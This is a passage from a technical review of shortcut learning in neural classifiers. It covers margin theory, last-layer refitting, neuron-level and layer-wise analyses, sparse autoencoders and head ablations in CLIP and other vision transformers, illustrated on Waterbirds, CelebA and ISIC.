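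Refitting the last layer on balanced data amounts to setting *p* to 0.5, which makes the shortcut's log-odds zero. The minority error rate drops from 37.2% to 11.0%, but the majority error rate rises from 1.7% to 11.0%, so the overall error rate doubles on data like the training set.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes to keep the shortcut and refit its weight, as in the last column of the table. In a domain where the agreement rate is 0.1, the shortcut is as informative as it was at 0.9, provided that the network reverses the sign of its weight. Labels for the new domain are usually missing, so the method uses the core mechanism's predictions as stand-in labels. It fits a separate shortcut predictor to these labels, corrects it for the errors in them, and only then adds it to the core predictor. Fitting the combined score directly would give a shortcut score of zero, because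 the core mechanism already agrees with its own predictions. The paper proves that, with complementary cues and enough unlabelled data, the method converges to the best classifier for the new domain, even when the core predictor is only slightly better than chance.

### If the core feature settles the label

In the illustration, the shortcut helps because the core evidence is sometimes wrong. This is also true of coloured digits, a common test set whose designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time. Waterbirds is different, because the bird determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that if a feature fully determines the label, the background adds no information once the feature is known. The best rule on the training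 distribution therefore ignores the shortcut, and a network can drive its loss to zero without it.

The objection holds for a network that reads the core feature perfectly on every example. A trained network has only an estimate of that feature, learned from a limited number of examples, and the estimate can be uncertain for a half-hidden bird even when its species is not in doubt. Whether this uncertainty is enough to keep the shortcut in use depends on how training reaches its solution.

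Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied a case with two inputs, a core feature that equals the label and a shortcut that takes two values. The max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight at any agreement rate below 1. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) had proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to this classifier, but extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as 1/ln *t* with training time *t*, and more slowly at higher agreement rates. The summed margin follows the same pattern, because *s* settles at a constant while *c* grows like ln *t*. Halving the ratio means roughly squaring the training time. At *c* = 15, which Qiu and colleagues consider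 a likely upper limit in practice, the shortcut still contributes 1.10 to the margin.

Slow convergence explains why the shortcut remains but not why test accuracy falls. At *c* = 15 the minority margin is about 14, so the shortcut would have to become many times stronger than in training to change an answer. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect in neural networks by giving every training image one copy with the shortcut aligned and one with it reversed, then duplicating the aligned copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new images to fit, but the networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's strength and its correlation with the label.

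Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause: some examples are harder than others. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, the weights had to grow with the number of training images, perhaps because larger samples contain more awkward cases. Classifying all images by the core feature alone therefore takes large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier relies mostly on the shortcut for the majority and uses the core feature just enough to get the few minority images right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it uses the shortcut.

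Their theorem gives a lower bound of roughly 1 − 2√*r* on the shortcut's weight, where *r* is the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. If *r* is 1/16, the bound is 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1, which is enough to bring the closest examples to the boundary. As the minority group shrinks, *r* approaches 0 and the bound approaches 1.

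Puli and colleagues showed that a classifier can also fit minority examples by memorising them instead of using the core feature. Their inputs have 300 numbers. The first is the shortcut multiplied by 10, the second is the label, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples at an agreement rate of 0.9 and tested it at 0.1. It classified every training example correctly and its loss fell to about 10^(−9), but test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the others.

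Because the shortcut input is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it gives as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core input. The shortcut doesn't fit the 100 or so minority examples, so the classifier fits them through their noise. Summing these examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives weights that raise each one's margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs. The effect on any other example is random and grows only with the square root of that number. New minority examples have different noise, so the memorised weights don't help, and the shortcut determines most of their predicted labels. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a small enough minority group, enough noise inputs and a strong enough shortcut, the converged classifier has *s* greater than *c*. This holds even when there are fewer weights than training examples, as in the experiment.

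This kind of memorisation could explain why the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fitted every training image but still misclassified many test images in its worst group. Accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this explanation.

### Penalising large margins

If training keeps the shortcut because it favors larger margins, then limiting the margins should remove it. In the summed model, equal margins on majority and minority examples mean *c* + *s* = *c* − *s*, so *s* must be 0. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear task, when there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with exactly the same margin on every training example uses only the core input. Their margin control losses fall as the margin grows to a threshold, then rise beyond it. On several image and language tasks, these losses reduced shortcut learning at least as well as methods that train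 a second model, and they did not need shortcut labels during training.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that a shortcut can dominate the output even when training penalises the margin. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. They treat each of the kernel's eigenfunctions as a feature. These are output patterns that training learns separately, and those with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. They analyse a linear network on clustered data, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land, where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The directions of these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues.

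They also keep larger weights after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on a cluster's direction under squared-error loss has the size

*w* = *πm* / (*v* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take two majority clusters with 45% of the data each, two minority clusters with 5% each, and *m* = 1. With a variance of 0.1, a majority direction gets a weight of 0.82 and a minority direction 0.33. At 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no variance all of them are 1. The imbalance therefore comes from the spread within clusters, much as the errors in the illustration came from uneven core evidence.

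Lim and colleagues then add a multiple of the squared output to the cross-entropy, which penalises large margins. As the multiple grows, the relative weights of the features approach those under squared error, where the majority directions still dominate. They conclude that the bias towards large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. In a small two-layer network trained on four clusters, the stronger of two penalties produced a boundary that matched the one under squared error.

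The two theorems are compatible because they assume different data. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core input equals the label exactly, so squared error would also select it and ignore the shortcut. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, no linear score gives every example the same margin, so the penalty cannot make the margins equal. Margin control should therefore work best where the network detects the core feature about equally well on every example, which is doubtful for photographs of birds.

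The proofs in the kernel analysis cover only linear networks and normally distributed clusters, and the result on learning speed also assumes infinite width. A majority cluster such as waterbirds on water contains the bird as well as the water, so a large weight on its direction is not only a weight on the shortcut. Lim and colleagues treat the two as the same because the images in Waterbirds group by background. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, and found that the shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test images. The alignment is therefore evidence that the kernel favours whatever the network ended up predicting, and weaker evidence that it favours backgrounds or faces as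 such.

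## Do the two cues sit in separate parts of an image classifier?

In networks trained on photographs, unlike those trained on strings of signs, researchers cannot tell from a neuron's incoming weights which cue it computes. They have therefore worked backwards from the last layer, a linear layer that turns the activations of the final hidden layer into logits. Replacing only this layer recovers most of the accuracy lost to a shortcut on minority groups. This could happen whether separate neurons carry the two cues or the same neurons carry both. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some image networks contain both neurons that carry one cue and neurons that carry two.

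### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network on the ordinary data, with its unequal groups. They then discard the last layer and freeze everything before it. They keep every held-out image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They run these images through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations of the final hidden layer. Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of neurons, they add a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and use the average of the ten sets of weights as the new last layer.

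Tests of the procedure used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because blond men make up only 1% of the images.

| Data set | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
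| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy, weighted by group size as before, falls because the network stops relying on a cue that helps on the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy is close to that of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training the entire network to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image. Refitting produced smaller gains on text. A BERT model's worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words.

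### Present but under-weighted

The balanced images do not change the frozen layers, and a linear layer can only compute a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The jump on Waterbirds therefore means that, after ordinary training, the frozen layers already encoded the type of bird in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and that the original last layer gave this information too little weight relative to the background.

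If poor weighting is the main problem, a method that protects the minority groups throughout training should gain little from refitting the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on four image and two text data sets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across all six data sets, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had a refitted last layer. Group DRO had evidently improved the weighting of the features rather than the features themselves.

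To rule out effects of pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 from scratch on images that put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture. The digit was the shortcut, and the lower picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a refitted layer classified the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on lower pictures alone. When the digit always matched, the network got every image in its worst group wrong. A refitted layer could still classify the lower picture if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse if it showed a car or a truck.

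Refitting on balanced data also corrects the imbalance between classes, so its effect on the shortcut looks larger than it is. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with different minority shares but the same total number of images. When half of each class had each background, so that the background was uninformative, the network still recognised only about 84% of waterbirds, against 98% of landbirds, probably because landbirds outnumber waterbirds more than three to one. At the usual minority share of 5%, the network classified 46% of waterbirds on land correctly, and refitting raised its worst-group accuracy to 82%. That is close to what training without the shortcut achieved, but some of the 36-point gain must come from giving waterbirds equal weight.

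### Two refits, two sets of neurons

Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in which neurons the last layer uses. In their networks trained on strings, where they knew which neurons computed the shortcut, refitting sharply reduced the weights on shortcut neurons relative to those on core neurons. The improvement was largest early in training, when the core margin was still small. This fits their loss calculation, in which the best shortcut margin falls as the core margin grows.

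To identify the neurons in image networks, one study refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the label and once to predict the shortcut, and checked which neurons had large weights each time. Very few had large weights in both refits, which the study interprets as a sign that image networks also contain two separate groups of neurons.

The test shows that a linear layer can read each cue while giving little weight to the neurons it uses for the other, but it does not show that each neuron responds to only one cue. If each refit gave large weights to 100 of 1,000 neurons and the choices were unrelated, chance alone would put only about 10 neurons on both lists. A penalty that favours zero weights can also leave out neurons that respond to both cues, because when several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the fit may use one and drop the rest. A neuron with no weight in the shortcut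 refit may therefore still respond to the shortcut.

### Scoring single neurons

Le and colleagues examined the neurons directly. For each neuron in the final hidden layer and each image, they used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients which regions of an image drive an activation. They kept the regions above a threshold and measured how much of that area lay on the shortcut. The neuron spurious score is the average over *N* images:

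*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ |*b*ᵢⱼ ∩ *m*ⱼ| / |*b*ᵢⱼ|

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is the set of highlighted pixels for neuron *i* on image *j*, and *m*ⱼ is the set of pixels the shortcut covers. If 700 of a neuron's 1,000 highlighted pixels lie on the shortcut, that image contributes 0.7 to an average over 50 training images.

The main test used ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant. In the training set, 47% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a coloured sticker, so a sticker always marks a benign lesion. The test set included malignant images with stickers inserted, a combination missing from the training set. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a sticker and 37% of those with one.

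The scores of its neurons ran from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 responded consistently to the sticker, and neurons below 0.2 mostly to the lesion. A large group in between responded to the lesion in some images and the sticker in others. When Le and colleagues cut the connections from the neurons above 0.7 to the output, accuracy on malignant lesions with a sticker rose from 37% to 40%, and average accuracy rose by one point. They had chosen these neurons by where in the image they respond, without checking whose removal would help, so the rise fits a parallel sum. But if the sticker's influence passed mainly through these neurons, removing them should have closed more of the 20-point gap between malignant lesions with and without a sticker.

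Refitting the last layer using Kirichenko and colleagues' method had a much larger effect, raising worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%. The refit set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the average spurious score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 while worst-group accuracy rose by 36 points. Le and colleagues conclude that the refit works by recombining neurons, without eliminating the learned shortcut.

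### Cancelling a shortcut without removing it

This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' account, in which the weights on shortcut neurons shrink. A small example shows how both can be right. Let the core and shortcut cues each be +1 or −1. Neuron A is mixed and outputs 2 × core + 2.5 × shortcut, while neuron B outputs only the shortcut. With last-layer weights of 1 on A and 0.5 on B, the network outputs 2 × core + 3 × shortcut, and every minority example has a margin of −1.

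| Last layer | Weight on A | Weight on B | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Neuron B removed | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 1 | −2.5 | 2 |

Removing the pure shortcut neuron (B) leaves every minority example misclassified, because most of the shortcut reaches the output through the mixed neuron (A). The refit uses B to subtract the shortcut from A, which makes the weight on B five times as large as before. This removes the shortcut from the output even though both neurons stay in use. An average of spurious scores over the neurons in use would stay the same, because it does not depend on the size or sign of the weights.

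When each neuron carries one cue, as in the experiments on strings, retraining the last layer shrinks the weights on the shortcut neurons and doesn't need to subtract anything. Last-layer retraining can therefore succeed whether neurons carry one cue or both, as long as some weighted sum of the activations follows the core feature and not the shortcut.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show whether a method removed the shortcut or only cancelled its effect. Le and colleagues also applied PruSC, a method some of them had developed earlier, which learns which weights to switch off throughout the network without changing the others. On ISIC it switched off 48% of the network and reached 73% worst-group accuracy, close to the 71% from refitting the last layer, but the average spurious score fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Refitting leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so fitting the last layer to the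 original training data again could bring the shortcut back.

Another experiment used only images without stickers to learn which weights to keep. The resulting subnetwork classified 93% of benign lesions correctly with or without a sticker. On malignant lesions it scored 49% without a sticker and 45% with one, so the sticker had lost almost all its influence. But the full network had scored 57% on malignant lesions without a sticker, so some of the discarded connections had evidently carried information about malignancy as well.

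### Vision transformers

The same analysis found no clear set of shortcut neurons in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The average score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues attribute the low scores to attention, which lets each neuron gather signals from the whole image and spreads out its highlighted region. They also traced attention from a square containing lesion to other parts of the image. In one layer, four of the twelve attention heads gave the sticker high attention scores, which suggests that information about both cues is combined before the last layer.

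The low scores are weaker evidence of mixing than the attention maps. A neuron that responds equally to every part of an image has a score equal to the share of the image that the shortcut covers. That share is low for a small sticker, as the explanation requires. But the background usually fills most of a bird photograph, so a neuron with a diffuse response should score high on Waterbirds, not 0.14. The formula also gives zero when a neuron has no highlighted region, which could lower the average for reasons unrelated to how the network separates its cues.

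Refitting the last layer still raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy, from 16% to 76% on ISIC and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds, again with little change in the average score. So a last layer can separate the two cues even in a network where single-neuron analysis cannot.

### Layer by layer

A last layer can use only what the earlier layers pass on. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided networks into six blocks, counting the final linear layer as one, and measured how much each block contributes to the damage. They trained one copy of a network on clean images, in which the shortcut cue does not predict the label, and another on skewed images, in which it does. They then built hybrids that take some blocks from one copy and train the other blocks on the opposite kind of data. All blocks train at the same time, on clean and skewed versions of the same images that differ only in whether the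 shortcut is present.

They use two measures, each expressed as a share of the extra error that the skewed data cause:

- Forgetting takes the early blocks from the skewed network and trains the later blocks on clean data. The extra error that remains is damage in the early blocks that clean later blocks cannot repair.
- Encoding takes the early blocks from the clean network and trains the later blocks on skewed data. The extra error that disappears is the part that depended on skewed early blocks.

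By moving the boundary one block at a time, they obtained the share that each block adds. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet gave these results:

| Block | Encoding, Waterbirds | Forgetting, Waterbirds | Encoding, CelebA | Forgetting, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% | −0.2% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% | −3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
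| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% | 64.5% | 15.9% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% | 6.2% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers encode the shortcut and deep layers forget the core feature. In the table, encoding does occur in earlier layers than forgetting, but "shallow" fits some cases better than others. In a vision transformer trained on images with a digit in the corner, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding. In the ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, the fifth block accounted for 65%. The data set and the architecture together explained more than four fifths of the variation in where encoding took place.

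The blocks' shares of the damage also overlap. In the transformer trained on digits, the encoding shares of the six blocks, each measured separately, sum to about 151%. Training any one of several blocks on clean data can prevent much of the same damage, so no block has its own separate share of the shortcut.

### What a refit can and cannot recover

The last layer's share is defined as the part of the damage that disappears when only that layer trains on clean data, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for it. Only the share from the earlier blocks, which is 33% of the damage on Waterbirds and 20% on CelebA, might reflect lost core information.

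On Waterbirds, the clean ResNet-18 had a test error of 2.1% and the skewed one 18.2%. A last layer trained on clean data would reduce the skewed network's error to roughly 7.4%, closing about 10.8 points of the 16.1-point gap. On CelebA, it would reduce the error from 19.4% to about 8.6%, compared with 5.9% for the clean network. Across the four architectures and three data sets in the main comparison, the last layer's share of the gap ranged from 67% to 88%.

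That comparison used a very strong shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with fully skewed ones, which on Waterbirds gives an agreement rate of about 0.996 if the clean backgrounds are half land and half water. When they replaced only 15 of every 16, the total damage shrank, but refitting the last layer repaired a smaller fraction of it. In the transformer trained on digits, that fraction fell from 81% to 64%, while the error that refitting could not repair fell from about 2.7 points to 1.9.

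Most of the remaining damage on Waterbirds arises in the fifth block, directly before the last layer. If that block also trains on clean data, less than 5% of the damage is left, so the core information must survive through the fourth block. The experiment does not show whether the fifth block loses this information or keeps it in a form that a linear layer cannot use.

The last layer is only partly at fault, as the encoding column shows. On Waterbirds, training the first five blocks on clean images and the last layer on skewed ones caused almost none of the damage. The last layer learns to rely on the background only when the earlier layers have made it prominent. Refitting the last layer repairs the output of a network whose features have already shifted towards the shortcut.

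The accuracy lost in that shift depends on how different the two cues are. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on images whose texture and shape point to different objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. A refit on images whose original texture had been replaced with an artistic style raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network from scratch on those images, which reached 81.4%. The refit also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. In the more extreme case of cars and trucks under handwritten digits, a perfectly predictive and much simpler shortcut left the core feature hard to decode.

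Better features raise the worst-group accuracy that refitting can reach. Izmailov and colleagues found that this accuracy rose in line with a network's ordinary accuracy and depended strongly on pretraining. With ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, they reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite images, where the task is to name the type of building or land use, their best accuracy in the worst region was 50%.

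### Separating mixed neurons

If most of the shortcut passes through mixed neurons, an alternative to cancelling it is to rewrite the activations so that each cue has its own neurons, and then remove the shortcut's neurons. A sparse autoencoder is designed to do this. It is a small network that expands the activations into a larger hidden layer and then reconstructs them, with a penalty that keeps most hidden neurons inactive on any given image. Ideally, each hidden neuron then responds to one recognisable feature.

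In 2026 Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such a network on the final hidden layer of image classifiers. On a small labelled set of images, they computed the correlation between each hidden neuron's activation and the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of neurons with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the activations, and passed them to the original, unchanged last layer. They compared the worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining on the same number of labelled images per group:

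| Network and data | Unmodified | Refit, 25 labels | Autoencoder, 25 labels | Refit, 200 labels | Autoencoder, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

With 25 labels per group, a refit must set many weights from 100 images, and on ISIC it made the ResNet-50 perform worse. The autoencoder needs labels only to rank its neurons, which takes far less data. It also worked with labelled images from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without stickers. Since every image in that set has the same diagnosis, the diagnosis cannot explain why a neuron correlates with the sticker.

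With 200 labels, the advantage on ResNet-50 almost vanishes, and on AlexNet, an older and simpler network, the refit does better on both data sets. One possible reason is that AlexNet's hidden neurons remain mixed after the expansion, so removing 1% of them leaves much of the shortcut in place. Only a refitted last layer can subtract what remains.

Ahsan and colleagues removed the ResNet-50 neurons that correlated with the shortcut and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on the minority group rose, which supports a parallel sum of the two cues. They do not report the effect of removing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much the choice of neurons mattered. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50's accuracy stayed level until they had removed more than 70% of the hidden neurons. They interpret this as a stable separation between the cues, but it also means that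 most of the hidden neurons were unnecessary for the task, so the plateau cannot show which neurons carry the shortcut and which carry the core feature.

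## How do shortcut and core signals combine inside CLIP?

Researchers usually have to infer which cue a neuron in an image classifier carries, for example from where in the picture it responds. They can measure cues more directly in a vision transformer, because its final image representation is the sum of the outputs of many components. Much of this work uses CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned web images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "An image of a waterbird" and "An image of a landbird" and picks the closest.

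CLIP relies on the background shortcut even though nobody trained it on the Waterbirds task. One version recognises 95% of landbirds on land but only 48% of landbirds on water. The shortcut must come from CLIP's web training images, in which waterbirds presumably also tend to appear near water. Nobody knows how often bird type and background matched in those images.

### The image vector as a sum

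CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector. It also keeps one extra vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the image vector. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block, which add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote out this total for the class token:

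*v* = *P z*₀ + Σₗ Σₕ *P a*ₗₕ + Σₗ *P m*ₗ

Here *z*₀ is the starting value of the class token, *a*ₗₕ is the output of head *h* in layer *l*, *m*ₗ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and *P* is a matrix that converts all of them to the space shared with text. The formula omits a normalisation step before *P*, which rescales the total by an amount that varies by picture. Gandelsman and colleagues measure this amount on each picture and treat it as a constant.

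The score for a class depends on the inner product of *v* with that class's text vector, so it is also a sum. A head's direct contribution to the margin is the inner product of *P a*ₗₕ with the difference between the two classes' text vectors. Suppose that, for a gull in a bamboo forest, the heads that respond to the bird add 0.02 to the margin and those that respond to the scenery subtract 0.03. If nothing else contributes, the margin is −0.01 and CLIP classifies the gull as a landbird.

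Qiu and colleagues had to assume that the margin is a sum, but in CLIP this follows from the architecture, at least for the last step of the computation. The cues may still share terms in that sum, since a single head could respond to both the bird and the background.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet pictures. Doing this for every feed-forward block lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a large model, ViT-L/14, only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing it for all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but including the last four reduced accuracy drastically. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in those layers.

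### Labelling heads with text

A head's contribution lies in the same space as the text vectors, so researchers can describe it in words. Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 3,498 short image descriptions. For each head, their algorithm, TextSpan, finds the description along which the head's outputs vary most from picture to picture, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search. When they replaced each head's output with the part captured by its 60 descriptions, and everything else with its average, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

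Some heads have a clear theme. In layer 22 of ViT-L, the top descriptions are shapes for head 1 (such as a semicircular arch and an isosceles triangle), kinds of scenery for head 2 (such as a park, a subway station and a lake), and colours for head 11. The top descriptions for head 11 of layer 21 are places, such as the Arizona desert and Alberta. Other heads have no single theme. The top descriptions for head 9 of layer 23 include "ornate cathedral", "detailed reptile close-up" and "Image with a seagull".

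### Removing the location heads

For the Waterbirds test, Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head's role by hand, based on its descriptions. They then replaced the direct contributions of all heads labelled "geolocation" or "image-location" with their averages. They do not list these heads by number, but the two location heads described above fit the labels. They chose the heads without checking which removals helped the minority groups. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

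| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

Only one of the three models therefore showed the gain from 48% to 73%. Removing randomly chosen heads produced at most 10 of those 25 points, although some of those heads may have been location heads.

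The smallest gain in worst-group accuracy, in ViT-H, understates how much of the shortcut was removed. ViT-H's accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but its worst group was waterbirds on land. Before the removal, it recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, where the background helps. The model is biased towards "landbird" on either background, and removing a background signal cannot correct that.

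### Does the removed part carry only the background?

If the heads carry only the shortcut, removing them leaves every picture with the core margin *c*. Accuracy should then fall in the two agreeing groups and rise in the two conflicting ones, until a bird is equally easy to recognise on either background. If they also carry information about the bird, removing them should lower *c* too.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, report all four group accuracies for CLIP and five other vision transformers. They scored each head and feed-forward block in the later layers by how closely its contribution follows the full image representation along text directions such as "sea", "beach" and "forest", rather than assigning it a single role. The other models have no text encoder, so Balasubramanian and colleagues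 trained linear maps from each component's contribution into CLIP's space. In each model they picked the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their direct contributions with the averages over Waterbirds.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 92.0% → 81.4% | 94.8% → 85.7% | 50.7% → 74.6% | 53.4% → 74.4% |
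| DINO | 98.5% → 94.4% | 98.2% → 95.6% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 83.2% → 94.3% |
| DeiT | 98.5% → 97.1% | 99.1% → 98.0% | 73.3% → 81.5% | 78.7% → 88.6% |
| Swin | 98.9% → 98.9% | 99.4% → 99.4% | 83.4% → 87.1% | 89.3% → 92.3% |

In CLIP, accuracy falls in both agreeing groups and rises in both conflicting groups, as expected if the shortcut and core signals add. The conflicting groups gain more than the agreeing groups lose because many conflicting pictures have margins near zero, where a small change reverses the prediction, while most agreeing pictures have margins well above zero.

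A rough calculation can recover *c* and *s* from these accuracies. Suppose that the margins in each group are normally distributed, with the same spread in every group. Each accuracy then corresponds to an average margin measured in units of that spread: 50% corresponds to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to about 2. For CLIP's waterbirds, the average margin is 1.41 on water and 0.02 on land. The core part *c* is the midpoint, 0.71, and the shortcut part *s* is half the difference, 0.69. After the removal, *c* is 0.78 and *s* is 0.12. Averaging waterbirds and landbirds gives these values:

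| Model | Core part *c* | Shortcut part *s* |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.16 |
| DINO | 1.52 → 1.56 | 0.62 → 0.09 |
| DeiT | 1.49 → 1.51 | 0.78 → 0.46 |
| Swin | 1.75 → 1.84 | 0.65 → 0.56 |

Removing the components hardly changes the core part in any of the four models, so they carried little information about the bird that the rest of the network lacked. The shortcut part shrinks by 78% in CLIP and 85% in DINO, but by only 41% in DeiT and 13% in Swin. Replacing a component with its average can shift all predictions towards one class, but the shift is the same on both backgrounds and cancels when the two bird types are averaged. The Swin figures are the least certain because accuracies near 99% depend on very few errors.

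Swin may change least because its shortcut is spread over more components. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that Swin's components encode features well in combination, but no single component responds strongly to any one feature. They also scored 134 components in Swin and 65 in DINO and DeiT, so removing ten took out a smaller share of Swin's. The difference between DINO and DeiT is harder to explain, since both learned from ImageNet and store useful features redundantly across layers. Only DeiT learned with labels, which may affect how background information is distributed across components. DINOv2, a later version of DINO, already had 96.7% worst-group accuracy, so there was little shortcut to remove.

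The same calculation on the ViT-L results of Gandelsman and colleagues shows a less complete removal of the shortcut. The shortcut part fell from 0.69 to 0.42, and the core part rose from 0.87 to 1.11. The rise in the core part explains why the agreeing groups barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.1% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 94.9% for landbirds on land. It could mean that the location heads had also made the margins noisier.

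### Influence through later layers

Both decompositions measure only what a component adds directly to the final vector. A head in layer 20 also changes the input to every later layer, and this influence remains when researchers replace only the head's direct contribution. If a later head used the background signal to help recognise the bird, as in a stack, removing the direct contribution of the background heads would not reveal this dependence, because the later head would still receive its usual input. The evidence for a parallel sum in CLIP therefore covers only the final addition.

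Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, used a form of ablation that does affect later layers. They reduced a head's attention to the image patches to a tenth and rescaled the weights, so that much less of the picture passed through the head. They studied retrieval, where the model has to find the picture that matches a caption. In a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, they ablated each head separately, then ablated together all the heads whose individual ablation had improved retrieval. Average recall rose from 79.9% to 82.5%.

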